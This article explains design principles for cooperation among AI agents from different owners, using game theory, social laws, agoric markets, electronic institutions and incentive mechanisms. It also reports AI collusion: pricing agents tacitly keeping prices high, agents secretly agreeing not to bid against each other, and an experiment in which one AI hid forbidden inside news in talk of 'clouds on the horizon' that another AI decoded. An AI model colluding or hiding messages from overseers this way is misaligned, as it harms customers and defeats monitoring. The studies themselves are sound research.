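# Design principles for cooperation among AI agents and between AI agents and people

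## Open multi-agent systems and what counts as cooperation in them

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Today it is usually a large language model with tools. Companies and private users run agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and adjust prices. These agents increasingly interact with agents that somebody else built and owns, in places such as shared codebases, marketplaces and airline check-in pages. No single party controls everything that happens there. Design principles for cooperation are proposals for how to build the agents and arrange the places where they interact so that the joint result is good for the people who run them and for the wider society.

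### Agents, principals and open systems

An agent is a program that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and then repeats these steps. A single prompt that returns a single answer involves no such loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars also work in a loop, but an agent built on a language model can take on a far wider range of tasks.

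An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do this without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same file. Two running copies of one program count as two agents because each works from its own context.

In many multi-agent systems, all the agents serve one purpose. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. These agents have different roles, but none has an objective that it could pursue against the others. In an open multi-agent system, by contrast, agents from different makers can enter and leave, and no one controls all of them.

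This definition joins two older ones. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) calls a system open if agents may come and go at any time, without necessarily notifying the rest. *Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008) calls a system open if its members' internal workings are not public, the members need not share a common measure of success, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. The second definition matters more for cooperation, because agents can have conflicting interests whether or not they come and go. Two rival negotiators have a conflict of interest even if neither ever leaves, while one company's delivery robots could join and leave a fleet all day without one. *PLATO* (2026) lists further things that can change while a system runs, including the agents' goals and capabilities. For example, if an owner replaces the model inside an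 agent, its partners have to deal with unfamiliar behaviour from an agent whose name hasn't changed.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, an employee asks the company's assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent. If that agent books a business-class seat from the wrong airport, the company can fix both agents. It also trusts them because it knows where they came from.

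In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules set by the participants or a mediating party, and their trust in one another depends on those rules. For example, each retailer's pricing agent on Amazon's marketplace works for its own shop, while Amazon sets the terms for all sellers.

Open environments have no central governing body. For example, when a personal agent set up with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, checks its user in for a flight on an airline's website, it has no register of acceptable counterparties to consult. Agents must either verify their counterparties or trust them without verification, and Reid and colleagues advise owners to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial.

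Both the federated tier and the open tier contain open multi-agent systems in the sense defined above, since Amazon writes the rules of its marketplace but does not control the sellers' agents. A deployment can also change tier without its owner doing anything. A shop may build a service agent for human customers and classify it under singular governance, but once a customer sends an agent to talk to it, the shop governs only one of the two agents. Such encounters are mostly unplanned so far. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted by mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, though agents working for different people could already encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code.

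### Cooperation and the prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation means acting so that the parties together do better than if each pursued only its own gain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes it as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. Cooperation requires some overlap of interests, so it is impossible where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Dafoe and colleagues think such situations are rare in the real world. Most real situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

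The standard model of the clash is the prisoner's dilemma. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, offer a setting that suits it. AI assistants of different users share an API, a service that programs call over a network, and the service slows down for everyone when the assistants together ask too much of it. The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. Cut down to two of them, A and B, the situation might look like this, with the payoff to A's user first in each cell:

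| | B restrains itself | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A takes all it can | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, holding back is cooperation and taking all one can is defection. If B holds back, A gets 3 by taking and 2 by holding back. If B takes, A gets 1 by taking and 0 by holding back. Taking is therefore A's dominant action, meaning that A does better by taking whatever B does. The payoffs are symmetric, so taking is B's dominant action too.

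When both take, they reach (1,1). This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. A party that switched to restraint would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium, because in every other cell at least one party is restraining itself and would gain 1 by taking instead. Yet moving from (1,1) to (2,2) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (1,1) to (3,0) would raise the total from 2 to 3, but it would not be a Pareto improvement because B's user would lose. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible, which here means every cell except (1,1). Situations in which each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, are called social dilemmas.

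Similar payoffs can arise in larger groups. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each of *n* players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, and the game doubles the pot and splits it equally among all *n*. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 3 − 2/*n* and a lone contributor gets 2/*n*. With 64 players, these payoffs are about 2.97 and 0.03, very close to those in the matrix above. Contributing always adds 1 to the group's total but lowers the contributor's own payoff by 1 − 2/*n*, which is half a unit with four players and almost a whole unit with 64.

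### Two loyal agents

Suppose each assistant is perfectly loyal. It knows exactly what its user wants, has no aims of its own and makes no mistakes. A's assistant works through the matrix and finds that taking all it can serves its user better whatever B's assistant does. Holding back would give up a point of its user's welfare to benefit a stranger, and a perfectly loyal agent would not do that. B's assistant reasons the same way. Each user ends up with 1 when both could have had 2, and an auditor who examined either agent would find no fault in it.

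Aligning each agent with its user therefore does not ensure a good joint result. Making the agents more loyal or more intelligent would not help, because the argument already assumes the maximum of both. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

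The argument's premises can be disputed. The payoffs have to include everything the users care about, so the game changes if a user would hate to leave a stranger with nothing. The argument also assumes that the two agents meet once and cannot bind themselves, but repetition, contracts or a mediator can make restraint the rational choice. Some decision theorists reject the dominance step when the two agents are near copies. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will compare a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1, and restrain itself. Hammond and colleagues point out that this case may be common among AI agents, since many run on the same underlying model. These objections do not show that loyalty alone is enough, because each adds something to it, whether a kinder user, a different situation or an unusual way of reasoning.

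Actual agents are less loyal than those assumed in the argument. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) reports tests of 13 leading models that acted for a principal while other people pushed back. The fixes that the researchers tried reduced leaks against the principal's interest but increased needless refusals.

Willis and colleagues explored the thought experiment with real models. They had three language models write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions to be selfish for half the strategies and to serve the group for the other half. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the set-ups of more successful peers. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell to a low level. Because the researchers told the models when to be selfish, the experiment tests which strategies spread by imitation, not how models behave by default.

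*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary work. Between four and sixteen researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of agents, one per researcher and free to message each other, achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

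Greed explains at most part of this result, although the result resembles the matrix. As the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Low scores were also associated with spending on jobs that never finished. In a second task, booking urgent patients into a full clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Such procedural advice would not help the two agents in the matrix, who already understand their situation perfectly. Separate loyal agents can therefore do far worse than one shared agent, and the incentive problem is one of several causes.

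### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on American practice and pulled over to the right, while the other had been trained on Indian practice and pulled over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

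Conflict is failure among agents with mixed motives. The term covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, including the (1,1) cell, even if no agent is hostile. For example, Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

Collusion is cooperation where it is unwanted, as when competing sellers keep prices high together.

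The scheme is useful because the outlook differs between classes. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, whereas more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. The scheme is less helpful for diagnosis. The stalled teams in the budget experiment technically fit the definition of conflict, since their users had different goals and the outcome was plainly wasteful, even though many of the agents had taken nothing. Hammond and colleagues treat failures of competence separately, as risk factors. Choosing a remedy requires looking at the cause of a failure as well as its class.

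The same scheme helps distinguish cooperation from coordination, which means choosing actions that fit together, such as driving on the same side of the road. A driver who alone breaks an established convention loses by it, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains. Two self-driving cars on one road are a borderline case, because each could get slightly ahead by overtaking dangerously. The harm from a crash so outweighs this gain that Hammond and colleagues treat the cars' goals as approximately identical and the problem as one of coordination.

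Obedience means doing what someone with authority has ordered. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and an agent "vertical" and the relation among several principals "horizontal", and they place cooperation mainly in the second. In a variant of the budget experiment that falls between the two, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In one version only the lead could change jobs, which amounts to central control, while in the other it could only advise. An agent that cancels its own user's job on the lead's advice is following a direction, but this is closer to cooperation because the agent could have refused and the direction did not come from its principal. Both versions outperformed the leaderless team at every team size.

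Collusion can look exactly like cooperation to the parties involved. If A and B in the matrix are shops and restraint means keeping prices high, (2,2) is still the best joint result for the two of them, but the table leaves out the customers who pay those prices. Cooperation is collusive when it harms others or defeats a rule meant to keep the parties separate. The hard case is a pair of pricing agents that have each learned, without communicating or intending to collude, that undercutting the other is unprofitable. Existing law may not cover them. Hammond and colleagues would still call this collusion, which is the sensible reading for a market designer because buyers pay the same high price either way.

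### Where a design principle applies

A design principle is a general claim about what to build or arrange to make cooperation more likely, specific enough to act on and test. It can apply to the agents, the rules of their interaction, or the human authority over both. For the shared API, a developer could train assistants to give some weight to other users. The operator could impose a quota or charge more at busy hours. The users could also decide who may set the quota, who hears complaints about it, and who can shut an assistant off.

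Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between the perspective of an individual, who wants an agent that cooperates well, and that of a planner, who wants good results for a whole population. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) emphasizes the planner's perspective, arguing that collective alignment will depend on the institutions that govern interaction as well as on the individual models.

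Computer scientists have long written rules of this kind. In one approach that Artikis and Pitt review, a "social law" is a list of actions, each paired with the conditions under which it is forbidden. The law must leave every agent at least one permitted action in every situation and still let agents reach their legitimate goals. Its designers assumed that everyone would comply. Artikis and Pitt object that members of open systems may break the rules, either deliberately or because they fail, so a law also needs a way to handle breaches and someone with the authority to enforce it.

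The tier determines how many of these levers a designer can use. A company that governs all its agents can use all of them. On a marketplace, it controls its own agent and must bargain over the rules or accept them. In an open environment, it may be able to change only its own agent, and doing that alone can hurt its user. In the prisoner's dilemma, an assistant that restrains itself when the other does not lowers its user's payoff from 1 to 0. Reid and colleagues expect the same with shared resources in practice, where an organisation whose agents hold back will soon lose out to those whose agents do not. They conclude that the limits have to come from the shared framework. Nobody yet has the authority to impose such a framework in the open tier.

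## Methods for designing systems whose agents come from different owners

A marketplace operator cannot rewrite the sellers' agents, but it decides the format of a bid, who may place one and what happens when a bid wins. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have developed several design methods in which the designer writes the rules of interaction and each owner decides how their own agent works. The methods differ in the kinds of rules they use (prohibitions, property rights, scripts for conversations) and in how much they assume about the agents.

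A small electricity market is enough to compare these methods. Four flats share a garage cable that can power two car chargers at once. Using a third trips the fuse and stops all charging. Charging runs from 10 pm to 6 am, so 16 charger-hours are available each night, and each car usually needs up to four. Every flat has a charging agent from a different maker, and only that agent has information about when its owner must leave and how far the car has to go.

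### Social laws

In the early 1990s, Stanford planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes preventing collisions between such robots with a social law, such as keeping to the right of the path. Every programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to do so, so the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating. The paper finds two more obvious methods inadequate in general. If one programmer controlled all the robots, that person would have to revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might be negotiating at every step in a busy building.

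Laws differ in how much freedom they leave agents. On a grid of *n* by *n* cells, Shoham and Tennenholtz first made robots without sensors follow one fixed route that snakes through every cell. The robots never collide, but a robot may need about *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring cell. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, uses one-way lanes and priority at junctions. With few robots on a large grid, a trip that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3*n* under this law. Each robot still plans which places to visit and in what order.

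In the garage, a rigid law would be a timetable in which flats 1 and 2 charge from 10 pm to 2 am, and flats 3 and 4 from 2 am to 6 am. The timetable protects the fuse, but flat 3's owner can never leave at 3 am with a full battery, even when flat 1's car is away.

A looser law needs only three prohibitions. An agent may not start while two chargers are running, may not start twice in one night, and may not run for more than four hours. If two agents try to start at the same moment, the lower flat number goes first. This law still guarantees four hours to any agent that keeps trying from 10 pm. Suppose flat 4 finds both places taken at 10 pm. Both sessions end by 2 am, and only one other flat could take either of the two freed places, so flat 4 gets a place by 2 am and finishes by 6 am.

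Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, recommend choosing, among the laws that let agents reach their goals, one that constrains them least. For example, a looser law is preferable to a fixed timetable if it permits everything in the timetable and much else. An agent can then change its plans when its owner's needs change, without disturbing the others.

Artikis and Pitt later reviewed laws of this kind. In the general model, the designer chooses the states that agents may need to move between. The law succeeds if an agent can always plan a way between any two of these states that works whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the others more predictable but leaves the agent fewer actions to plan with. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a suitable law is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, although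 some restricted cases are easy.

All of this assumes that the agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* that obeying may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. For example, if flat 2's owner has a long drive tomorrow, flat 2's agent gains by charging for six hours. Tennenholtz therefore studied stable laws for two agents that judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome. A law is stable if, when the other agent obeys, the permitted strategies all have equally good worst outcomes and no forbidden strategy has a better one.

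The prisoner's dilemma fails this test. The only law that guarantees both users a payoff of 2 forbids them to take all they can. That law is unstable because a user whose partner obeys it can get 3 by breaking it.

A convention prescribes one exact action for each agent, while a law can allow several. Tennenholtz showed that a stable law can exist where no stable convention does, because a cautious agent thinking of breaking the law has to allow for the worst action the law leaves open to the other agent. Some encounters have no stable law, and the designer then has to change the payoffs or prevent violations.

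### *Rules of Encounter*

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) concerns designers from rival companies who have to agree on how their agents will negotiate. It does not assume that the agents will be obedient. Each company will program its own agent to serve its own customer, but the companies can jointly set the protocol, which defines the possible deals and the steps by which agents reach one.

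*Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, seminar notes on the book, lists five criteria for a protocol. It should be efficient (agents reach deals on the Pareto frontier), stable (the intended strategies form an equilibrium), simple (it requires little computation and few messages), distributed (there is no central decision-maker) and symmetric (no agent has a special role). Designers often have to trade one criterion against another.

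Stability is hardest to achieve when agents have private information. In one of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples, two postmen may exchange letters before setting out. Each has letters for a near house and a distant house, on opposite sides of the post office. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes to the near house. But if one postman invents a letter for an address far beyond the near house, the only division both can accept sends him in that direction. He then delivers the letters for the near house and goes home.

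Rosenschein and Zlotkin remove the advantage by changing what counts as a deal. The postmen agree on odds and toss a weighted coin to decide who delivers everything, instead of dividing the letters. The protocol gives more of the joint work to whoever arrived with more letters, so the invented letter raises the liar's chance of delivering everything from one half to three quarters.

Even with this remedy, a postman may gain on some street plans by claiming a letter that does not exist, if he can write it when asked to hand it over. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that under the weighted coin an agent never gains by lying about its tasks if an extra task adds no more work to a larger set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. A designer therefore has to know how much work extra tasks add before choosing the protocol. According to the seminar notes, the theory also assumes that agents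 ignore future negotiations and cannot pay each other.

This problem arises in the garage on a night when one charger is broken and only eight hours of charging are left for four cars that need four hours each. If the rule divides the time in proportion to requests and every agent is honest, each gets two hours. But if one agent asks for eight hours, it gets 8 × 8/20, or 3.2 hours, and the other three get 1.6 each. A better rule gives every agent an equal share, up to the amount it asked for, and divides any unused time among the rest in the same way. Under this rule, an agent that asks for eight hours still gets two. The owners can program their agents however they like, because exaggerating no longer gets an agent more time.

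### Agoric open systems and *Gaming the Future*

Equal shares give an owner with a long drive ahead no more than one who is staying at home. A trade between them would help both. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed organising software in general through trade. They called such systems agoric, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting place and market. In an agoric system, storage space and processor time have owners, who charge programs for using them. The programs pass the cost on to whoever they serve and may add a profit.

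Trade requires property, and Miller and Drexler saw that a well-built computer system can make theft impossible, whereas a court can only punish it. Their design stops one program from reading or altering another's contents. A program can also get access to another only if it was created with that access, received it in a message from a program that already had it, or created the other program itself.

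They wanted to protect computing resources in the same way. Many systems give every running process an equal turn on the processor, so a program can take time from others by splitting itself into more processes. In an agoric system, it would have to buy the extra time. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes how to schedule processor time by auction.

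For the garage, the designer could issue two tokens for each hour of the night and give each flat four of the 16. A charger runs only for an agent that hands in a token for the current hour. An agent whose owner faces a long drive can buy six hours' worth, which the social law prohibited. The designer fixes what a token permits but lets the agents decide whether to trade and at what price. Bargaining adds overhead, however, and Miller and Drexler expected this overhead to exceed the benefit for small enough transactions, so that parts of any such economy would remain centrally planned, as the inside of a firm is.

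Miller later extended the idea from software to civilisation in *Gaming the Future*, written with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. The updated version, Duettmann (2024), is based on voluntary cooperation, meaning interactions that every party is free to refuse. People tend to accept only what they expect to benefit from, so many voluntary interactions over time should produce a series of Pareto improvements. Duettmann (2025), *Skim the Manual*, supports this with the history of contracts, which let people trade on promises, and of money, which then let them trade without finding a partner who wanted exactly what they had to offer.

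For AI, the programme recommends building a framework in which many agents with different goals keep each other in check, rather than building one powerful agent with the right values. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the earlier edition, adds that a principal should combine several imperfect controls, such as selecting the agent, inspecting its internals, restricting its actions, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. For instance, a restriction may miss a harmful act that the agent profits from, but a better reward could remove the motive.

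A voluntary trade benefits both parties, at least in their own estimation, but it can harm third parties. Miller and Drexler noted that an activity inside a computer need not pollute or otherwise affect anyone who has not agreed to it. In a garage, though, if flat 1 sells its tokens to a scooter company that charges damaged batteries there, both parties gain while the other flats bear the risk of fire. Voluntary trades can be assumed to be Pareto improvements only if property rights cover every effect that people care about.

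Contracts have gaps too. *Welcome New Players* acknowledges that people rely on custom, reputation and shame to fill them, and that artificial agents may have nothing similar.

### Electronic institutions

Tokens determine who may charge, but not how the agents find each other, negotiate or complain. An electronic institution is software that governs such dealings from start to finish. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) uses a Spanish fish market as its model. Sellers deliver fish, buyers register, and an auction takes place, followed by payment and collection.

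Each of these activities is a scene, a meeting with a script that sets which messages agents can send and in what order. The script refers to roles such as buyer and auctioneer, so any agent that takes on a role can follow it. A network of permitted transitions determines which scene an agent may enter next. The software also checks each message against what has happened so far. In an ascending auction, it rejects a bid that is no higher than the last one, and after a sale it reduces the winner's credit.

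The garage could become an institution with five scenes:

| Scene | Roles | Permitted messages | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | flat, manager | join, admit, refuse | The agent represents a flat that has no other agent |
| Booking | flat, manager | request an hour, confirm, refuse | Fewer than two bookings exist for that hour, and the flat has booked fewer than four |
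| Exchange | seller, buyer | offer an hour at a price, accept, decline | The seller holds the hour and the buyer has enough credit |
| Charging | flat, charger | start, stop | The flat holds the current hour |
| Settlement | flat, manager | pay, dispute | A meter reading supports the bill |

An agent that sends "start" at 3 am without holding that hour gets no electricity. Researchers call this regimentation, as opposed to enforcement, which means detecting and punishing breaches. Unlike a social law, regimentation does not depend on the agents' obedience. Each agent still decides when to speak, which of the possible messages to send, which scenes to join and which role to take.

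Agents can reach a bad result even when every move is valid. An electronic institution keeps their interactions orderly, but d'Inverno and colleagues do not intend it to calculate which outcomes are optimal or in equilibrium. In the garage, first-come booking favours the agent that sends its request a millisecond before the others, even if its owner hardly needs the car. The designer still needs something like the equal-share rule or an auction inside the booking scene.

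### Gaia and organisation-first engineering

Gaia is a method for working out which roles, conversations and rules a multi-agent system needs. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny introduced it, treating such a system as an organisation of interacting roles. The first version suited closed systems of benevolent agents. *Developing multiagent systems* (Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2003) extended the method to open systems. The same three researchers had argued in *Organisational rules as an abstraction for the analysis and design of multi-agent systems* that a list of roles does not fully specify such a system, because some rules apply to the organisation as a whole.

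In the analysis, the designer first divides the system into smaller organisations where that makes sense, and lists the things in the environment that agents can use or change. For the garage, these are the cable, the chargers and the meter. The designer then drafts the roles (driver, scheduler, meter reader, biller) and the protocols between them, such as requesting an hour or reporting a reading.

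The designer next sets the organisational rules. *Identify Organizational Rules*, a guide to this step, describes two decisions. The first is whether and when new agents may enter, and what position they get. The second is which behaviour counts as legitimate self-interest and which the organisation must prevent. In the garage, agents may haggle over the price of an hour but may not falsify a meter reading.

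Other rules govern the order of roles. In a conference example from *Gaia Organizational Rules Example*, an agent can take on the role of drawing up the programme only after an agent in another role has collected all the reviews. Similarly, billing in the garage has to wait for the meter reading. The designer might also add a rule that no agent may read the meter for its own flat.

The designer chooses the structure only at this point, for example one scheduler for everyone or direct bargaining between flats, and then completes the roles and protocols to suit it. The last step is to define the types of agent that will play the roles and the services they will provide. The designer can do this for the garage's own scheduler and biller, but for the flats' agents can only publish the role and its rules and let each maker decide how to build an agent that fits. Gaia is therefore most useful for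 finding gaps in the rules, such as nobody being responsible for the meter, and helps less in judging whether self-interested agents will comply.

### Free conversation and general tools

All these methods assume that the designer can list the relevant moves in advance, but an agent built on a language model, with access to email, a web browser and a command line, has no short list of moves.

Social laws are the first of these methods to have problems, because they prohibit actions. The single action "run a command" could start a charger, read a neighbour's calendar or rewrite the booking file. Permitting it would allow all three, but forbidding it would make the agent useless, so the prohibition has to refer to the command's effect.

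Electronic institutions assume that agents interact only through the listed messages. Two charging agents with email could agree privately never to bid against each other, and every message they then sent inside the institution would be valid. Reading their conversations might not reveal the agreement either. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad inside news about Microsoft. It was not supposed to disclose the news but was free to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI system decoded the hint and based its investment advice on it.

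The results in *Rules of Encounter* are also less secure when agents have options beyond those in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's proofs, which cover a defined set of deals in a single meeting. For example, an agent might offer a favour next week or threaten to complain to a third party.

Control at the point where actions take effect survives best. d'Inverno and colleagues mention correspondence chess, in which players have sent moves by post, email and homing pigeon. The players may write whatever else they like, but only a legal move changes the position on the board. Charging agents could likewise haggle in plain English and then record the result as one of the institution's fixed messages. The charger would respond only to the recorded booking.

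Miller and Drexler's access rules still give partial protection when agents use language. An agent without access to a neighbour's calendar cannot open it, however cleverly it words the request. But the rules let an agent receive access from another that already has it, and an agent can use language in many ways to persuade another to share its access. The neighbour's protection therefore depends on how well the neighbour's agent resists persuasion.

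*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) sets out a research agenda for adapting these methods to buildings where the agents of tenants, owners and operators share equipment. A digital twin, a simulation model of the building, checks each command before it reaches the equipment and blocks any that break a rule. Ordinary rules, such as the permitted range of room temperatures, are fairly easy to change. For example, a tenant's agent might be allowed to relax that range by up to one degree. Other rules are harder to amend, mainly because they protect people who are absent when the agents bargain, such as future tenants.

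Ghoroghi cautions that blocking commands cannot guarantee that every rule is kept, because the check applies to commands while many of the rules concern physical conditions. A room can become too cold even though every command passed the check, perhaps because the model of the building was wrong. The equipment therefore needs a safe setting to fall back on when a command is refused, and somebody has to monitor what happens after one is approved. Checking requests one at a time also encourages agents to rush to claim spare capacity, which is the same fault as first-come booking in the garage.

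Van der Schaar's *The Agent Network* is a broader proposal, in which millions of agents with different owners share infrastructure. Its four layers handle discovery and communication, negotiation, task execution, and governance. The network provides protocols and leaves all strategy to the agents and their owners, much as an electronic institution does. Unlike the fish market, it lets agents choose the language and protocol for each interaction. This helps agents from different makers understand each other, but it makes their messages harder to check, because software cannot compare a message with a script that two agents have just invented. The execution and governance layers must therefore do more of the checking.

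According to Ghoroghi, the new frameworks for language-model agents still lack the older theory's proofs about when honesty is an agent's best strategy and which combinations of goals no mechanism can achieve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' 2026 work is a partial exception, because it connects with that theory by treating the governance of such agents in simple markets as an incentive design problem.

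Controlling effects also requires a point that the effects must pass through, such as the one cable and two chargers in the garage or the valves and switches in a building. An agent that can write to any website and message any stranger has no comparable bottleneck, and a complete list of its harmful effects would be about as hard to write as a complete list of its moves.

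## Incentives that make cooperation pay

A designer who cannot block every harmful move may still be able to make such moves unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma over the shared API, each assistant takes all it can because this earns its user more than holding back. A cooperation mechanism adds something to such a situation that makes cooperation a rational choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Under its definition, a mechanism must leave agents all their original options and add no value from outside, which rules out bans on defection and subsidies for cooperation.

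A mutual promise to hold back is not enough, because each assistant still earns more by breaking it. If only A's assistant binds itself, that does not help either, because B's can then take all it can and get 3 points.

None of the four mechanisms requires an agent to care about anyone except its own user, which suits open systems.

### Repetition

Suppose the same two assistants meet on the API hour after hour, and each can see what the other did before. After each hour, they meet again with probability δ. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy in which each assistant holds back until either one takes too much, then takes as much as it can forever.

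If A's assistant sticks to this, it gets 2 points every hour. If it defects, it gets 3 points now but only 1 in each later hour, because B's assistant never forgives it. Defecting therefore gains 1 point at once and loses 1 point in every later hour. The expected number of later hours is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ),

which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2. From that value upwards, defecting does not pay. At δ = 0.8 the assistants can expect four more meetings, so a defector loses 4 points on average to gain 1.

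The threat is credible, because once B's assistant takes all it can, A's does best to do the same. But it works only if neither assistant knows which meeting will be their last. In a known last meeting, both would defect because there would be no later meeting in which to retaliate. They would then defect in the meeting before it too, since doing so could not change what happens in the last one, and so on back to the first meeting.

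Under grim trigger, a single error ends cooperation for good, such as a network fault that makes a modest request look greedy. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, also sustains cooperation with these payoffs when δ is at least 1/2. After one mistake, though, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that more forgiving variants can do better because they break this cycle.

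Repeated interaction also encourages cooperation only if the same parties meet again and recognise each other. A personal agent that checks its user in with an airline once a year has little reason to protect its future dealings with that airline's agent.

### Reputation

Reputation extends the threat of retaliation to strangers. Partners change every round, but each agent can see how its new partner treated others. If A's assistant takes too much from B's, C's assistant can penalize A's for it later. The calculation is the same as for repeated interactions with one partner, provided every future partner learns of the defection and responds to it.

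Interpreting an agent's record is harder than remembering how one partner behaved. Suppose A's record shows a defection against B. A may have cheated B, or may have been punishing B for cheating another agent. A rule called standing separates these cases. An agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and an agent defects against a partner that has lost its standing. To judge A, a third agent, C, has to know B's standing at the time, which depends on how B had treated its own partners and on what their standing was.

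Tewolde and colleagues test two forms of reputation. The simpler form shows an agent what its partner did in recent rounds. The fuller form adds the histories of that partner's past partners and of those partners' own partners. Both depend on accurate records tied to the right agents, which an open system would first have to provide.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party with a published plan to which agents can hand over their decision. Suppose its plan is to hold back for both assistants if both delegate, and to take all it can for an assistant that delegates alone. The prisoner's dilemma gains a row and a column:

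| | B restrains itself | B takes all it can | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A takes all it can | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating always earns A more than holding back. It also earns A more than taking if B delegates, and never earns less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both assistants to delegate, because one that stopped delegating would drop from 2 points to 1 or 0.

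The mediator needs a plan for when only one player delegates. If it held back on behalf of anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as holding back, and a partner could exploit the delegator for 3 points.

Both sides have to trust whoever runs the mediator to follow the published plan, and that operator may have aims of its own. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, want mediation to begin even earlier, when principals choose which agents to deploy. They use "mediation" more broadly, to include banning options. In one of their examples, two parties choose bargaining agents, and only one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, each party gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the party that lost it drops slightly to 3.85, while the other rises to 4.62, which raises the total from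 7.80 to 8.47.

They also analysed data on bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both sides to models from one company raised the total payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one outdated model. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than no restriction. A platform that sells its own models would have a commercial reason to impose the restriction whether or not it helped.

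Madmon and Tennenholtz respond that a mediator should explain its interventions and that, where fairness matters, its designer can require that it leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Optional delegation automatically gives some of this protection, since an assistant that distrusts the mediator can decide for itself, but the assistant cannot opt out of a platform-wide ban.

### Contracts

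A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both assistants sign an agreement that if only one of them takes all it can, it must pay the other *p* points:

| | B restrains itself | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | *p*, 3 − *p* |
| A takes all it can | 3 − *p*, *p* | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 points by holding back and 3 − *p* by taking. If B takes, A gets *p* by holding back and 1 by taking. Holding back is better in both cases when the payment *p* is greater than 1 point, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy. When both assistants cooperate, neither makes a payment.

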